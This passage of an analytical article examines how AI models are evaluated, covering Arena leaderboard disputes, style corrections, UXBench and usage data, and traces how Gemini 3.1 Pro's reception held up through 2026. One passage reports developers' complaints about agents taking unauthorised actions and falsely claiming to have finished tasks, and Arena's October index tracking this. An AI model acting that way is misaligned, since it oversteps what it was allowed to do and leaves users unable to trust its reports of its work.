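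Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's rules favoured large companies. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. The paper reports that between January and March, Meta tested 27 unreleased models there under false names, and Google tested ten. A company could see all the scores in private and then release the best model.

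Some of that advantage is luck. Every rating contains some random error, so the highest of several ratings will on average be too high, even if the models are identical. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097.

Arena replied that the two ratings of the same model were within the normal margin of error, and that any company could test as many models as Arena had room for. The two sides also disagreed about how much repeated testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues' simulations don't settle this, because one passage of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions and another gives 50 points for 20. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ.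 It put the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in. Eleven points is plausible if luck is the only cause, since the best of 50 identical models should score about 2.25 standard deviations too high, which is 11 points if the standard deviation is five.

New votes remove luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version whose style voters like best. Arena finds this acceptable because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Willison was disappointed that an earlier reply from Arena didn't address this point. He thinks letting companies test dozens of versions and publish only the winner's score encourages them to game the ranking and hides how well the others did.

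Google also received more Arena data than most developers. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the total and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models combined received 29.7%. When they added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test several versions of a model privately, and Arena sends those results only to the company. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been on the list for about seven weeks when it ranked third in April, so luck in private tests should no longer have mattered much. Google may have tuned the model to please voters, but that would make its lower rank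 in coding harder to explain.

### Correcting for style

One of Arena's most important corrections began because its ranking didn't match people's experience. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked why Claude ranked so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". They suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers, so they included answer length and the number of headings, bold phrases and list items in the analysis. This let them estimate how much each feature attracts votes and how strong each model is with those effects removed.

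LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, reported that the ranking changed. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place with a version of GPT-4o, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model climbed to third. In this case, users' impressions had reflected a real fault in the measurement. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

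The correction doesn't help when voters fail to notice a factual error. *Style Over Substance* (2025), which tested older models, reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. Surge AI disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it checked, though it may have applied stricter standards than the voters did.

Statistical corrections can also remove something users care about. Scale AI, another company that sells evaluation services, runs a rival ranking that collects votes during ordinary conversations in its own chat program. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes corrections for length, formatting and loading time. Correcting for loading time makes sense when comparing the quality of answers, but it leaves out delays that are part of the user's experience, such as waiting more than a minute and a half for Gemini to reply to "hi".

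### Learning from real users' reactions

In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the reactions of people using an AI model for their own purposes. The researchers, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese company Tencent, took 7,400 test cases from more than 70,000 exchanges with a Chinese AI assistant, whose users had agreed to share their conversations.

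People rarely rate replies. In 40,000 conversations, Hong and colleagues found only 65 clicks on the dislike button, but more than 10,000 cases where a user repeated a question and nearly 5,000 where a user rephrased one. They also looked for complaints and for replies that the user had apparently skimmed, meaning that the next message came within 30 seconds and after less than 0.15 seconds per character of the reply (15 seconds for a reply of 100 characters). An AI model checked the cases flagged by these rules.

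The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a model reads a conversation and predicts whether the user liked the last reply. In the second, it writes a new reply to a request where the original one had got negative feedback. The third asks it to respond to a user who has just complained. These are some of the results for the 26 models in the study:

| Model | Disliked replies recognised | New replies judged good | Responses to complaints judged good |
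|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 57.1% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.7% | 50.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.5% | 44.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.1% | 30.8% | 5.4% |
| GLM-5 | 36.4% | 53.0% | 10.4% |

All 26 models were much better at recognising replies that users had liked than ones they had disliked. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 91.6% of the liked replies but missed about half of the disliked ones. Three customer service professionals, each judging 50 cases, were right between 66% and 74% of the time overall. That was no better than the strongest models, but they caught at least 72% of the disliked replies.

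Only 11% of the disliked replies had a factual error as their main fault. The most common faults were wordiness (34%) and leaving the task incomplete (25%). A test that checks only whether an answer is correct would miss most of what annoyed these users.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of 26 models at writing new replies, well ahead of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. This is some of the best evidence in its favour, since the benchmark covers everyday requests and was built around user satisfaction. It came only 14th at responding to complaints, but that ranking is uncertain because its gap from the leader, Opus 4.6, could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 produced 64 good responses in 500 cases and Gemini produced 46.

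The main weakness of the second and third tasks is that no user saw the new replies. Hong and colleagues graded them with one of Tencent's own models, which they had trained on about 17,000 replies with real user feedback. On the first task, this judge was right 77.2% of the time, more often than any of the 26 models but still wrong in nearly one case in four. When the researchers gave human experts pairs of replies, one that the judge had rated good and one it had rated bad, the experts preferred the good one 83.3% of the time, in a sample of only 30.

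The researchers trained their own judge because general-purpose models often favour replies from related models. GPT-5.1 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80.6% of comparisons when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but Gemini won 83.8% when it was the judge. Claude Opus 4.7, however, preferred Gemini's replies to its own in 74.2% of cases, so Gemini's lead doesn't depend entirely on Tencent's judge.

UXBench doesn't contradict the developers' complaints, because each model wrote only one reply per case, mostly to ordinary questions in Chinese, and never had to edit a file or finish a long task. Its results fit the reports that Gemini was better at single answers than at longer work.

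*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses people's follow-up messages in a similar way. If someone asks for a travel plan and then asks how much it costs, they probably expected prices in the first reply. The researchers extracted an average of 2.91 such expectations from each of 12,000 conversations and graded how well new replies met them. GPT-4o scored highest, with 2.72 out of 5, but it was also the judge. Scores were low partly because the method uses only expectations that an earlier reply had failed to meet. The study tested six older models, none of them Gemini, so it can't be used to rank Gemini 3.1 Pro.

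### What people use and keep using

Choosing a model for real work has consequences for the user, unlike voting on a website. If developers try Gemini for a week and then go back to Claude, that is better evidence than a post written on the first evening. The available figures are seldom that clear. METR mentions that Claude Code writes about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That shows the tool is popular, but not whether people like the model, the harness or the subscription price. It also omits Gemini's contribution when a developer asks it to diagnose a bug and then has Claude write the fix.

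Price and distribution can make usage overstate or understate how much people like a model. Google redirected requests for Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro in March, so a count of requests would have shown 3.1 Pro gaining users on the day that people were protesting about having to use it. Mowshowitz counted as a retained subscriber even though he hardly used his subscription. A company may also reasonably choose Gemini because it costs less, even if it doesn't think Gemini is the better model.

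More detailed records of use can help. In June 2026, Arena introduced a ranking based on what happens while people use agents on its site, including whether they download the resulting files, express disapproval or try again. Such signals are easy to misread. One of them, steerability, at first measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Under that rule, a model that made ten mistakes and fixed eight would score better than one that made two and fixed one. In September, Arena changed the measure to reward models that get things right without correction.

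In October, Arena added an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task. Many developers had complained of similar behaviour in February, when it had no public ranking of this kind.

The length of a conversation alone can't show whether it went well, because people leave when they get a good answer as well as when they give up. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor attempt to fix the problem, probably because the users had given up.

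### What each method captures and misses

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users' posts | Specific faults, including ones that nobody thought to test | How common the faults are |
| Surveys | Opinions about ordinary work from a wider group | Whether the opinions are correct, and what people who didn't respond think |
| Randomised trials | The effect on time or finished work | People who refuse to take part, and models released after the trial |
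| Blind votes | Preferences without knowledge of the brand | Errors that voters don't notice, and most of what happens in long jobs |
| UXBench | Everyday dissatisfaction, including wordiness | Work with files and tools, and real users' reactions to the new replies |
| Usage data | What people choose when they have work to do | Why they chose it, and what they would choose at equal prices |
| Benchmarks | Performance on identical tasks, which testers can repeat cheaply | Habits that the scoring rules ignore |

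A fairer test of the complaints about Gemini would combine several of these methods. Developers could bring their own tasks, and a program could randomly assign each task to Gemini or Claude, using the same harness and hiding the model's name. The researchers would record the time each task took, including corrections, and ask the developers whether they would use that model again. Some developers might recognise a model by its style, and a shared harness could suit one model better than the other. But nobody would have to work without AI, so this trial should lose fewer participants than METR's did.

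## Did the first verdict hold up over the rest of 2026?

Without a trial like that, later events are the next best check. The people who were unimpressed by Gemini 3.1 Pro in February were in effect predicting that it would not win developers away from Claude and Codex, and most of what followed seems to fit that prediction. But a February model could fall far down the rankings by autumn either because it was always weaker in use than its scores suggested or because other companies released better ones. The most useful evidence therefore comes from the spring, when the competition had changed least, and from how people received later Gemini models.

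Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from third place to 38th on Epoch AI's index by November because newer models overtook it, which would have happened whether or not the early complaints were fair.

### Google's engineers and Claude Code

By April, some Google engineers preferred Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. For security reasons, Google bars most employees from using such tools, but three former employees said some teams at Google DeepMind used Claude Code, including people working on Gemini.

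These engineers could use Gemini freely and had good reason to want it to be good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only two months old and still near the top of the rankings, so their preference supports the view that it was weaker in use than on benchmarks.

The engineers' choice is not conclusive evidence about the model, because they were choosing a product as well. Google had spread its coding tools across half a dozen brands, and engineers who tried the internal ones often ran into limits on computing power. Kathy Korevec, who had led one of those products before leaving for OpenAI, blamed parallel tools and overlapping work. "That's not a talent problem," she wrote. "It's a systems problem." A Google spokesperson said employees had adopted Antigravity and other internal tools enthusiastically.

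Keith Zhai, co-founder of a web-agent startup, told Bloomberg that many engineers switched between Claude Code and Codex, and that Google often wasn't considered. Dusto had given a similar account in February, when Gemini was the lowest priority of three.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin seems to have agreed that there was a problem. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) quotes an April memo in which he told DeepMind staff that Google must "urgently bridge the gap" with Claude in agentic coding. Brin may have exaggerated the gap to get staff to work faster, but agentic coding was the kind of work users had complained about, and 3.1 Pro was Google's best model at the time.

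By April, though, the competition had already changed since the launch. Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos, a much more powerful model than Opus 4.6.

In June, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about using AI, said Gemini 3.1 Pro was "very clearly lagging". By then Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mollick's remark is good evidence that Gemini had fallen behind, but not that its February scores had overstated its ability.

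### The flagship that never came

Google had planned to replace 3.1 Pro by then. At Google's developer conference in May, chief executive Sundar Pichai said Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June. Google had built the model especially to catch up in coding and agentic tasks, according to Sophia and Singh's Reuters story, *Alphabet's Gemini delay, spending worries loom over earnings*.

On June 12, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a US export control order, and it could not restore them until late in the month. That would have been a good time for Google to release a new flagship, but it had none to offer Anthropic's customers.

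On 16 July, Bloomberg reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule because its coding fell short of Google's internal goals. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026) summarises the report, which drew on ten current and former employees. Google had changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing. Google told Reuters that it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models".

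The delay shows what Google thought needed fixing, though it concerned a different model and isn't direct evidence of what 3.1 Pro was like to work with. If the only problems in February had been a bad launch and an unfair reputation, Google would have had little reason to design the next model around coding and agents. The failed attempt with new training data also suggests that the weakness was hard to fix.

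Competition can also explain part of the delay. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 a week before Bloomberg's story, and a model that would have been impressive in May could look ordinary by July. Google had also discarded some candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash, its cheaper and faster line, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026).

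Google was also short of computing power. Modifying a Flash model takes less of it than modifying a Pro model, so several teams can try different changes to Flash at the same time. Dias cites a Reuters report that tight capacity and internal disputes had left areas such as coding short of resources. He points out that Google was meanwhile renting its chips to Anthropic, which had reportedly committed to spend $200 billion over five years on Google's cloud and chips. A lack of resources could have delayed 3.5 Pro even if 3.1 Pro had been excellent.

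Some people concluded that Google had dropped out of the leading group. The technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote in *Google (Again) Clearly Needs to Unite Their AI Clans* that the company "lacks a true frontier model at the moment".

On Alphabet's earnings call on 22 July, Pichai disagreed when analysts asked about the delay. "We've had clearly frontier models," he said, adding that Google was still at the frontier in many respects. But he said it needed to improve at "coding and agentic coding" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*). He also said Google would need Gemini 4 for the next frontier (Southern, 2026, *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*).

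Pichai had an interest in reassuring investors, so his admission is more informative than his confidence. The admission also matches Google's caution about agentic work when it launched 3.1 Pro.

On 5 August, Google reorganised its AI leadership. Demis Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind, with fewer management duties, and his deputy Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as its head. Two of Gemini's original technical leaders left to found a startup. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters story, connects the changes to Google's attempt to regain the lead. The changes show how seriously Google took its position in August, but they are not evidence about the quality of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it had released in February.

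### Overtaken by Flash

Google never released 3.5 Pro. Instead, it released four Flash models between May and early September. The last of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, became Google's highest-ranked model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 2 September, though it was only tenth overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had ranked first in February, was now below one of Google's cheap models.

Shao reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting each passed about 74% of their runs on DeepSWE, which tests whether an agent can turn a short request into a working change to an existing codebase. Gemini took more steps and generated more tokens, but it cost an average of $2.36 per task, compared with $11.84 for Opus. Many of the complaints about 3.1 Pro came from this kind of task, so Google seems to have made real progress on it within seven months.

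Customers still disagreed about the Flash line in July, before 3.8 came out. A product manager at the design company Figma told Bloomberg that the Flash model of the time offered "a sweet spot of speed and quality". The head of Platzi, an education company, found it slower and more expensive than its predecessor and far less capable than competing models. His team had moved to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*.

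### Still a preview in September

On 30 September, Google's documentation still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview, more than seven months after the company promised to make it generally available "soon". It was also the only Pro model open to new users. Tuffin (2026) found in *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* that Google served Gemini 2.5 Pro only to customers who had used it before, and recommended 3.8 Flash for new projects.

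Some customers badly wanted a Pro model. In mid-September, a developer called waldrews asked on Hacker News whether Google had killed its "enterprise workhorse model". His company used Gemini to process millions of cases, each with hundreds of thousands of tokens of documents. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing quite like it for this work, even at more than ten times the price. He wrote that the newer Flash models beat the old Pro models on benchmarks but were worse at applying complicated rules to very large documents.

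The costs show how much that difference mattered to him. He put a thousand-page document at about 300,000 tokens. Reading one costs $1.20 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its higher rate for long prompts, and about 22 cents at 3.8 Flash's September price, assuming no surcharge for length. For the same money, he could have run Flash five times on every document. But five answers are useful only if the correct one can be identified, and his company could not have people check millions of cases. When someone suggested having several agents verify the work, he replied that this suited interactive development better than his kind of job.

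This is a good argument against judging models by their benchmark averages, and here it favours the larger Gemini models, but it is a weaker defence of 3.1 Pro. Waldrews was worried about losing 2.5 Pro, and he could not use 3.1 Pro for work subject to US restrictions because it was still a preview. Google gave similar advice to other businesses. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, Vu_Thanh_Tung asked about relying on a preview model, and a reply on Google's forum suggested stable models for enterprise work. 3.1 Pro's trouble finding passages in very long texts also counts against it, though Waldrews's documents were much shorter than the million tokens at which it did badly.

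Other developers in the thread disagreed with him. One called Flash "the new Pro", and another thought 3.8 Flash at its high setting was better than 3.1 Pro. A third, davedx, was testing carefully before switching. His team had seen some regressions, but the newer Flash models worked well for what the team needed.

On 2 November, Google announced that from 1 December it would send all requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash, the replacement that waldrews had argued against. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) warns that programs using certain older settings would get errors after the change. The switch also removed the model that the disappointed fiction writer had gone back to.

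Gemini 3.1 Pro had no shutdown date at the end of September. That may have changed since, because Google announced further model retirements on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. By then, developers could choose from newer large Gemini models.

### More people were using Gemini

The general public's usage is evidence against the view that the model failed. In a US panel run by the measurement company Comscore, Gemini's share of the prompts people typed into AI assistants rose from 17% in January to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the Gemini app's Pro model for most of that period. Dias, who thinks Google is unlikely to lead in AI, considers these figures the strongest point against his view.

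Many of those prompts probably went to Flash models, and Google can promote its assistant through Android, Chrome and Search, so the figures don't measure how much people liked 3.1 Pro. But Gemini kept growing despite the developers' verdict. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe or help with a letter needs one good answer, and many people had praised Gemini's single answers.

### The reception of Gemini 4

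Google announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September, but at first only a small group of cyber defenders could use it. A second model, Carbon, followed on 28 October and also went to security specialists first. On 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Carbon's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Neon came out eight days later.

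One developer tested Carbon on his own production code the morning after its general release. *Two Hours of Carbon* (paddo, 2026) reports that 17 of Carbon's 20 runs were clean, one more than Argon and the best result of any model he had tried. The one-run difference means little, because with only 20 runs the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. But his report is more informative than most of those from February because he used real code and counted results.

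He was less happy about the time and the cost. Carbon took 30 minutes per fix and generated more tokens than any other model he had tested. He ran four sessions at once on a $99.99 subscription and hit the limit after two hours, with 13 runs finished and four still going. Google had said that Carbon used more tokens than Argon to "explore thoroughly".

Neon addressed part of this problem. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon 61 points on the Intelligence Index, one more than Carbon, and ranks it third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These scores aren't comparable with 3.1 Pro's 57, which came from the February version of the index. Neon took about 21 minutes per task, compared with about 36 for Carbon. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini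 app.

The results for coding agents are more relevant to the complaints about 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis now had a separate index for them, which tests a model together with a harness that developers actually use:

| Model | Harness | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | Antigravity CLI | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |

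A one-point lead is too small to matter, but Google had caught up with Anthropic, with each company's model running in its own harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, had gained almost nothing from Google's harness on Terminal-Bench.

Performance on office work had improved as well. On AA-Briefcase, Neon had the highest rating for the presentation of its documents, 45 points above second-placed Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the usual rating scale, a lead of that size means winning about 56% of comparisons with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost heavily to Sonnet 4.6 on GDPval-AA, an older test of office work.

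The programmer and teacher Flavio Copes published a favourable review after five days, *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (Copes, 2026). He had tried Neon on a few small tasks and also relied on a long review by another developer, Theo, who had used it constantly on real projects. Copes's main reservation was that Neon uses too much reasoning on easy requests. When he asked for a small program to read data files, it used almost eight times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 5.5 and cost three times as much, despite its lower price per token.

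### Did scores and experience agree better?

These early reports agree with the measurements in several places. Paddo's 30 minutes per fix is close to the 36 minutes per task that Artificial Analysis measured for Carbon, although the tasks and settings were different. Copes advised people to leave Neon at its high setting and avoid the more expensive one above it. Artificial Analysis found that the more expensive setting added only a point on the index and lowered the score on a test of understanding complex PDF files from 33.4% to 28.0%.

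The comparison with February also suggests that 3.1 Pro declined not only because other models overtook it, but also because it had a real weakness in agentic work, which Google later reduced. Many developers didn't want 3.1 Pro even when it was first on the Intelligence Index, while Neon was only third and got a warmer reception from the developers who reviewed it. Prejudice against Gemini fits this difference less well, since it should have hurt Carbon and Neon too. The October experiment with misleading advice also supports a real weakness, since 3.1 Pro was often easier to mislead than Opus 4.8, although Opus was a newer model.

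There is still little evidence for the warmer reception. Paddo and Copes are two bloggers who wrote within days of the release, and Gemini 3 Pro also won a lot of praise in its first days. Users of Gemini 2.5 Pro became more critical after months of work with it, and by early December nobody had used Neon for that long.

Different benchmarks still ranked the models differently. Copes reports that on SimpleBench, which tests everyday reasoning with trick questions, Neon came second with 94.4%, while GPT-6.2 Astra came 17th with 77.3%. On Artificial Analysis's index, Astra was ahead of Neon. Whether Neon was cheaper than Fable 5.2 also depended on the task. Neon cost less than half as much per coding task, but on SimpleBench's short questions it wrote more than four times as many tokens and cost $7.99 per run, compared with $5.15 for Fable.
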